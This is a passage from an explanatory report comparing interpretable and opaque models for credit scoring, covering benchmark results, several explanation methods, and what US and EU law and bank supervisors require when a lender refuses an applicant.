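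Based on the ratings in the last column, the EBM should beat the linear model on about 90% of datasets but LightGBM on only about 20%. With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM have nearly the same rating. Tuning and combining versions adds 326 points to LightGBM's rating and only 90 to the EBM's, probably because the additive form leaves less to tune. Untuned EBMs still trail some untuned boosted trees, since CatBoost is 230 points ahead with its default settings.

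Elo counts a narrow win the same as a large one. Erickson and colleagues also calculated how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, as a percentage of a given model's error. This gap averaged 8.3% for LightGBM, 14.4% for the EBM and 30.6% for the linear model, all tuned and combined, so the EBM was much closer to LightGBM than to the linear model. If the best method on a dataset had an AUROC of 0.80, for example, those percentages would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.78, 0.77 and 0.71.

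The rating may slightly overstate how well a single readable EBM predicts. By default, the benchmark averages the predictions of eight copies of a model, each trained on a different part of the data. For numerical outcomes, the average of several EBMs is another EBM, whose curves are the averages of the original curves, but averaging probabilities for a yes-or-no outcome gives a model that is no longer exactly additive. The benchmark also let EBMs run past the one-hour training limit, though this affected few runs.

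The overall ratings combine datasets ranging from 748 to 150,000 rows, and foundation models were strongest on the small ones. TabPFN v2 could run on only 33 of the 51 datasets, those with up to 10,000 training rows, yet its tuned and combined version came first on 11 datasets, more than any other entry. Newer foundation models now lead the rankings, so the gap between EBMs and the best available model has grown.

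Additive models can match boosted trees on small tables with few columns, as they did on one collection of numerical tasks in the TabDistill experiments. In the XNNTab study, logistic regression, a simpler readable model, nearly matched boosted trees on German credit but fell far behind on forest types, a much larger table. Size alone may not explain the difference, because forest types are also much easier to predict from the columns than loan defaults are.

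TabArena's financial tables include FICO's home-equity data, credit-card defaults and company bankruptcies. But its first version covers only data for which a random split is appropriate, so it can't show whether a simple model loses less accuracy than a complicated one when economic conditions change. That matters to a lender whose loans run for years.

### A network that has to predict analysts' forecasts

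Another approach, the concept bottleneck, keeps the neural network but forces its middle layer to hold quantities named before training. The prediction can use only these quantities. With XNNTab and FICO's latent features, by contrast, descriptions have to be found for whatever the network has learned. A concept bottleneck requires labelled examples of each quantity, which most tables lack. Such examples exist for the stock market because analysts publish forecasts for thousands of companies.

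*Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* uses nine measures of analysts' opinions:

- the latest revision to forecasts of earnings per share
- the change in analysts' recommendations
- a measure combining changes in forecasts with accruals, an accounting quantity
- the gap between long-term and short-term earnings forecasts
- forecast earnings per share
- the spread between different analysts' forecasts
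- earnings revisions over a longer period
- an estimate of the company's value based on forecasts
- a measure of analysts' optimism.

The analysts' figures are not inputs. The network receives 114 facts about each company and a summary of 123 economic indicators, which a second network has compressed to 32 numbers. Two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 neurons, lead to nine outputs, one for each measure. A linear formula then turns the nine outputs into a predicted return:

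predicted return = a + b1·c1 + b2·c2 + ... + b9·c9

Training minimises

error in predicted return + λ × (sum of the errors in the nine measures)

With λ at zero, nothing ties the nine outputs to their names. Larger values make the outputs match analysts' opinions more closely. The data cover 4,683 US companies from 1994 to 2023, and the researchers tested the model on about the last ten years. The out-of-sample R² depended on how far ahead the model had to forecast:

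| Return over the next | λ = 0 | Best result with λ of 0.1 or more | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| month | 0.72% | 0.41% | −0.03% |
| three months | 3.37% | 4.01% | 3.95% |
| six months | 4.34% | 6.91% | 5.95% |
| year | 7.63% | 10.46% | 9.37% |

The researchers' explanation is that analysts forecast earnings over quarters and years, so their opinions reflect slow changes in a company's business. These changes matter for a year's return, but next month's return depends mostly on short-lived events. Requiring the network's nine outputs to resemble analysts' opinions limits how well it can use short-lived signals. At longer horizons, the same requirement helps keep the network from fitting chance patterns.

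The analysts' measures may have helped partly by making the network easier to train. For annual returns, the error on the training data fell as λ rose. A second goal can't improve the best fit a network could achieve on the first, so the network with λ at zero must have stopped short of its best fit.

### How solid is the annual gain?

The network with λ set to zero still passes everything through nine numbers and a linear formula. The comparison therefore shows that using nine named numbers worked better than using nine unnamed ones. It does not show whether the model would beat a network with no bottleneck.

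The gain also depends on the size of the economic summary and how it is produced. With λ at 0.3, the R² for annual returns was −7.86% when the summary had eight numbers, 3.70% with 16, 10.46% with 32 and 4.44% with 64. With eight numbers, tying the outputs to analysts' opinions made the forecasts worse. When a standard linear method of compression replaced the second network, raising λ reduced the R². Ten years of tests contain only about ten separate annual returns for each company, so a setting could easily look good by luck.

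One of the baselines is uncertain too. The R² for the annual model with λ at zero is 7.63% in the main results but 4.34% in the comparison of summary sizes. The R² for six-month returns is also 4.34%, which suggests a copying error.

Trading results were also better with the named measures. The Sharpe ratio of a portfolio based on the forecasts rose from 1.10 with λ at zero to 1.44 with λ at 0.3. The portfolio replaced about 60% of its holdings each month, and at a trading cost of 0.75% the ratios fell to 0.77 and 1.11, respectively.

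The names of the outputs are the model's weakest part. At λ = 1, the output for forecast earnings per share matched the real measure well, with an R² of 71%, but the average R² over all nine outputs was 24%. The output called "change in recommendation" had an R² of −0.16%, so it did not track changes in recommendations at all. Yet when the researchers used the nine outputs to explain annual returns in the training data, this output had the strongest statistical evidence of an effect and the largest coefficient, −3.91, compared with +0.03 for the real measure. The coefficient may be so large partly because the output hardly varies, but an analyst who trusted the name would also get the direction of the effect wrong.

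In the same test, the nine outputs together explained 8.35% of the variation in annual returns, while the real opinions explained 0.40%. The outputs were bound to have some advantage, because training had fitted them to those same returns. Still, most of their information about returns evidently isn't in the opinions they are named after. The linear formula is easy to read, but several of its terms don't mean what their names suggest.

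### A separate linear model for each row

Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, train a network that outputs the weights of a linear model instead of a prediction. Each row gets its own weights:

score = w0(x) + w1(x)·x1 + ... + wn(x)·xn

Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. To explain a prediction, the method multiplies each weight by its column's value. On 35 classification datasets with between 690 and 539,383 rows, the model was not statistically significantly worse than CatBoost or an ordinary network of the same design. It was significantly better than logistic regression and single decision trees. On the 18 datasets with two classes, it also beat neural additive models, which learn each column's curve with a small network.

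The formula barely restricts the model, which makes the accuracy less surprising. For the applicant (2, 1, −1), three different formulas give the loan network's score of 0.5: −2 + u − 0.5a, −2 + 0.875u + 0.25m − 0.5a, and −2 + 1.25u. The penalty would favour the last, which leaves out account age, because its weights are the smallest. Only training on the other rows leads the network to weights that also work for similar applicants.

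In a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, the linear model for one point classified its ten nearest neighbours from each class with 84% accuracy, and its 100 nearest from each class with 77% accuracy. A point's weights therefore carry some information about nearby cases, but they fit those cases only roughly.

A weight also doesn't show how the score would change if the applicant's data changed, because the weights change too. Suppose the network sets the weight on utilisation (u) equal to the number of missed payments (m) and every other weight to zero, so the score is m × u. For an applicant with u = 2 and m = 1, the weight on missed payments is zero, yet raising m to 2 doubles the score from 2 to 4.

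The results on artificial data fit this concern. Kadra and colleagues measured faithfulness by comparing attributions with changes in the prediction, where 1 is a perfect score. On linear data, their method scored 0.987 and Kernel SHAP, applied to an ordinary network, scored 0.981. On non-linear data, their method scored 0.621 and Kernel SHAP scored 0.970. Their method did slightly better on another measure, infidelity, and was much faster, taking 0.01 seconds on the German credit dataset compared with 17.69 seconds for SHAP. It is a convenient way to get attributions, but a lender still couldn't read the network that chooses the weights.

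### Predictions from similar past cases

A tabular foundation model can also show which past cases a prediction came from. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last stage of TabICL with a weighted average of the labels in the table. They call the result KernelICL. One version sets the weights by distance:

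weight of past case i = exp(−γ × d²) / (sum of the same quantity over all past cases)

Here d is the distance between the new case and the past case in the network's internal representation, and γ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. TabICL normally represents a row differently depending on whether it is a labelled example or a row to predict, which would make distances between the two meaningless. The researchers therefore also process the labelled rows as if they were new ones, so that identical rows get the same representation.

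On 55 datasets with two classes, this version was 82.87% accurate. A control model with the same additional training but an ordinary final stage scored 82.91%, so making every weight visible lowered accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. The standard TabICL, which averages many runs, scored 83.33%.

Visible weights are useful only if there are few enough to inspect. Miftachov and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which converts a set of weights into an equivalent number of equally weighted cases. Weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, for example, have a perplexity of 2.3. The version above had an average perplexity of about 29% of the training rows. Another version, which averages the nearest cases equally, needed about 12% of the rows. With 10,000 past borrowers, that would be about 1,200 people, too many for a loan officer to review. Limiting this second version to the five nearest cases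 lowered its accuracy from 82.79% to 81.28%.

A user can easily look up five similar borrowers but can't see why the network treats them as similar. On a table of diabetes patients, the five nearest cases had especially similar glucose levels and body mass index, which are known risk factors. This is encouraging, but it is an average over 154 patients. The network learned its representation by predicting labels, so two borrowers may be close mainly because it predicts the same outcome for both, even if their circumstances differ.

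Miftachov and colleagues also describe GAMformer, a foundation model that produces a curve for each column of a new table in one step. It gives the same kind of explanation as an EBM without training a model for each table.

### When does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin's case against a general trade-off depends partly on how noisy the data are. If nobody can predict defaults very well, many different models will perform about equally, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. The FICO challenge and the German credit results fit this argument, but the forest data and the EBM's position on TabArena don't. On TabArena, careful tuning gave boosted trees a clear lead.

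Some of the evidence against a trade-off between readability and accuracy comes from models that make only part of their calculation visible. KernelICL and the row-by-row linear models lose little accuracy because an opaque network still does most of the calculation. KernelICL's accuracy fell once it used few enough past cases for a person to check.

The comparison also depends on the columns. Erickson and colleagues tested models without designing new columns for each dataset, and acknowledge that doing so could change the rankings. Additive models may have the most to gain, because they can't build complicated combinations for themselves. An additive model with the original three columns can't reproduce the loan network exactly. If an analyst adds two columns, p = u + m − a and q = u − m, it can:

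log-odds = −2 + 0.5·max(0, p) + 0.5·max(0, q)

The model is now a sum of two simple curves and loses no accuracy. But the columns p and q are the sums inside h1 and h2, and lenders have no word for q, so the analyst now has the same naming problem with the columns as with the neurons.

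## Which explanations do lenders and supervisors require and use?

The choice between attributions, surrogates and readable models depends partly on what a lender must explain and to whom. US law entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons, and EU law gives people a right to understand automated credit decisions. Bank supervisors want evidence that a bank understands its models well enough to control their risks. Lenders can meet all of these requirements without interpreting individual neurons.

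### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. These must be the principal reasons and describe factors the lender actually considered. Telling applicants that their score was too low isn't enough. Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, but according to its official commentary, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender can name a factor without explaining how it affected the decision, such as "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

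The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published two circulars on how this duty applies to complex algorithms. In the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), the CFPB took the view that a lender can't blame missing or vague reasons on its model's complexity. It also warned that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, so the lender must be able to check their accuracy.

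The second circular, from the CFPB (2023), dealt with the checklist of reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. A lender could not tick the nearest item if it didn't accurately describe the reason for the refusal. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient income" would probably not meet the requirement.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The bureau told people not to rely on the withdrawn guidance or enforce it during a further review, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025). It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", as quoted in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* from the trade association America's Credit Unions.

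The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted. A lender with a complicated model must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons, but it has less official guidance on what counts as accurate.

### From attributions to reason codes

Lenders usually keep a list of standard phrases, called reason codes, each tied to one or more columns. A lender can turn attributions into a list of reasons in four steps:

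1. Calculate each column's attribution relative to a chosen reference.
2. Drop the columns that lowered the applicant's risk.
3. Add together the attributions of columns that share a reason code, rank the totals and keep no more than four.
4. Replace each total with its phrase.

For the applicant (2, 1, −1), the Shapley values relative to the average applicant were 1.75 for utilisation, 0.5 for account age and 0.25 for missed payments. All three raised the risk, so the refusal letter would list high credit utilisation, a short credit history and missed payments, in that order.

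The reference in step 1 has a counterpart in Regulation B. The official commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a scorecard. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each column with an average, then reports the columns with the largest shortfalls. The average is taken over either all applicants or those who barely passed. The lender can use another method if the results are substantially similar. In an additive model, the interventional Shapley value relative to the same group equals this shortfall, apart from the scale.

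The loan network has no separate points for each column, and the two comparisons lead to different letters. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with log-odds above −1, and the only applicants who just pass are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Averaging the attributions relative to those two people gives the second row:

| Reference | Utilisation | Account age | Missed payments | Reasons in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
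| Average applicant | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | utilisation, account age, missed payments |
| Applicants who just pass | 1.125 | 0.5 | −0.125 | utilisation, account age |

Regulation B doesn't settle which letter is right, and both follow from correct calculations.

### A reason that would not change the decision

The letter based on the average applicant has a more serious problem, because the score would still be 0.5 and the lender would still refuse if this applicant had never missed a payment. Someone who paid every bill on time for a year because of the letter would not improve their score if the other columns stayed the same.

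The lender could catch this by improving one column at a time and rerunning the model. Average utilisation alone would be enough for approval. A much older account (a = 2) would also be enough, but the applicant could only wait for that.

A reason can fail this test and still be worth keeping. If the applicant cut utilisation only to 0.5, the score would be −0.75, which is still a refusal. If they also had no missed payments, the score would be −1, and the lender would approve the loan. Missed payments therefore matter to this applicant once utilisation has fallen far enough, but a ranked list of three phrases can't show this.

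The network uses the missed-payments column, but that column received only 10% of the total attribution. Regulation B sets no percentage at which a factor becomes a principal reason, so whether to include missed payments in the letter is a legal judgement.

The other steps can go wrong too. Suppose five columns measure use of credit slightly differently and each adds 0.2 to an applicant's log-odds, while four unrelated columns add 0.3 each. Without grouping, the letter lists the four unrelated columns and omits use of credit, even though the five columns' total of 1.0 is by far the largest contribution. Grouping solves this, but someone has to decide which columns belong together.

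Hwang and colleagues found that when several attributions are close in value, the order of the reasons can also change from one run of SHAP to the next. A reason code for a composite column such as "ExternalRiskEstimate" can be accurate without helping the applicant.

### A right to an explanation in the European Union

In the leading EU case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was in fact good. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court asked the Court of Justice what that means in practice.

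According to the CJEU's press release on case C-203/22, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that automates credit assessments must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that isn't a concise and intelligible explanation.

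Sending the loan applicant the formulas for h1 and h2 would fail this standard, although they describe the network completely. A list of Shapley values would show which data the lender used, but it could mislead the applicant about how different data would have changed the result. Results from rerunning the model with different data would show this directly. The Court suggested providing this kind of information but did not require it, so other explanations may also be acceptable.

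A company can't withhold information simply by calling its model a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Credit agencies can't avoid these duties by leaving the final decision to a lender. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* describes an earlier ruling in which the Court treated producing a score as a decision in itself, because the bank relied on it heavily and nearly always refused people with poor scores.

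The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers must document high-risk systems and make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and people must be able to oversee them.

These duties don't apply yet. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date.

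The Act has its own right to an explanation in Article 86, which lets a person ask what role a high-risk system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so it is unclear whether an applicant could use Article 86 before December 2027. The GDPR right applies in the meantime.

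### What validators and supervisors need

A validator, either a bank employee or a hired expert, checks a model independently of the team that built it. Validators care less about a single refusal than about how the model behaves across all applicants, including groups for which it performs badly.

The current US guidance is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators published in April 2026 to replace their 2011 guidance. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, so it applies to ordinary credit models and probably to a tabular foundation model that outputs only a chance of default.

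The regulators divide validation into three parts: assessing whether a model's design makes sense, comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and monitoring it as conditions change. For models whose theory is hard to evaluate, they suggest "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models, but don't prescribe a particular method. The guidance is not binding. Regulators won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

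Supervisors in other countries face the same difficulty, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The paper reviews model risk guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US, including the US guidance that has since changed. Few mention explainability by name, but many imply it, for instance by expecting senior managers to understand a model well enough to challenge it. Banks also have to apply stricter checks to riskier models, and complexity raises a model's risk rating, so the models that are hardest to explain need the most explanation.

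Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend fitting the explanation to its audience. Customers need to know what drove their own result, and a statement such as how much less debt would have secured a mortgage may suit them best. Developers, validators and regulators need to understand the model's general behaviour. The needs of the three groups differ roughly as follows:

| Who | Main question | Useful evidence |
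|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did the lender refuse me, and what would change that? | a few accurate reasons, and results from rerunning the model with different details |
| Validator | Does the model work for this purpose, and where does it fail? | tests on later data, each column's effect across applicants, comparisons with simpler models, repeated runs of the explanations |
| Supervisor | Can the bank control the risks? | documentation, validation reports, limits on use, a plan for switching the model off |

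An explanation that is useful to a validator, an applicant or a supervisor may not be useful to the others. A validator may use a chart of average absolute SHAP values to spot a column the model should not depend on, but an applicant can't learn from it why they were refused. An accurate letter to one applicant gives a supervisor no evidence that the bank's estimates will hold up in a recession.

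Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also suggest that supervisors could accept a model that falls slightly short on explainability if it clearly and significantly outperforms simpler ones. In return, the bank would test its stability often, monitor its output, keep people involved and be ready to withdraw it quickly. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could allow complex methods only for some kinds of loan, or limit how far these methods can reduce the requirement.

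This is a sensible condition, and some credit models would fail it. On the German credit data, for example, boosted trees did not clearly outperform logistic regression. A bank with millions of loans could measure a small gain much more precisely, but it would still have to show that the gain lasts when economic conditions change.

### Which methods do firms use?

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that three-quarters used AI. Among those users, 81% used some explanation method, and more than half of firms used at least three. The most common were general rankings of how much each column matters (72%) and Shapley values (64%).

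The survey covered AI uses from cybersecurity to insurance, so the percentages for credit models alone could be quite different. It also didn't show whether firms sent the explanations to customers or used them only internally. Both leading methods work with input columns, which suits the models firms have. Boosted trees, the most common type at 32% of AI uses, have no hidden features to inspect. Transformer-based models came second with 10%.

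Even with several explanation methods, many firms evidently don't fully understand the AI they use. Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they only partly understood the technology they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. Firms mostly attributed their lack of understanding to models bought from other companies.

That problem seems to be growing. In 2024, outside suppliers provided 33% of AI uses. They also provided about a third of the most important systems, since firms rated the same share of supplied uses as highly important as of AI uses overall. A new survey, which the regulators published on 26 October 2026, found that 86% of firms had adopted AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*) and that third-party AI was present in 53% of the most important systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of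 high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The two surveys may have counted slightly differently, but the difference between their results is large.

Bank executives may also be willing to give up some transparency. *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 executives in 31 countries, 63% of whom said they would consider less transparent AI if it performed better. Only 18% said their bank had fully working governance for AI models. SAS and Microsoft, which sell AI software to banks, sponsored the survey, and the 63% figure measures willingness to consider less transparent AI rather than actual use of it.

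### Does any rule require lenders to inspect hidden features?

None of these US or EU rules requires a lender to inspect or name the hidden features of a credit model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also describe no such requirement in the guidelines they reviewed. They discuss research on the inner workings of models only for language models and other generative AI.

The US bank regulators' guidance offers "interpretability measures" only as one option, and the term need not mean looking inside a model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for understanding a model's inner workings and "explainability" for giving reasons for its output, but they note that the US standards agency NIST defines the two words the other way round. The Court of Justice rejected the bare algorithm as an explanation and suggested describing how different data would change the result, although its phrase "procedure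 and principles actually applied" could sound like a demand for the model's inner workings.

A firm may be unable to inspect a model it buys from a supplier. The US regulators acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology, but still expect it to understand the model's design and performance and to monitor its results. Under the stricter guidelines in the United Arab Emirates, a third-party model is unfit for use if the firm doesn't fully understand it. A validator who can only send applications to the model and read the scores can still calculate attributions, fit a surrogate and test changes to an application, but can't use probes, ablation or sparse autoencoders, which need access to the activations.

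A lender can use hidden features to explain refusals, as FICO does when it writes phrases for the states of its two-column neurons. The lender would then have to show that the phrases accurately give the principal reasons for each refusal, as it would with Shapley values.
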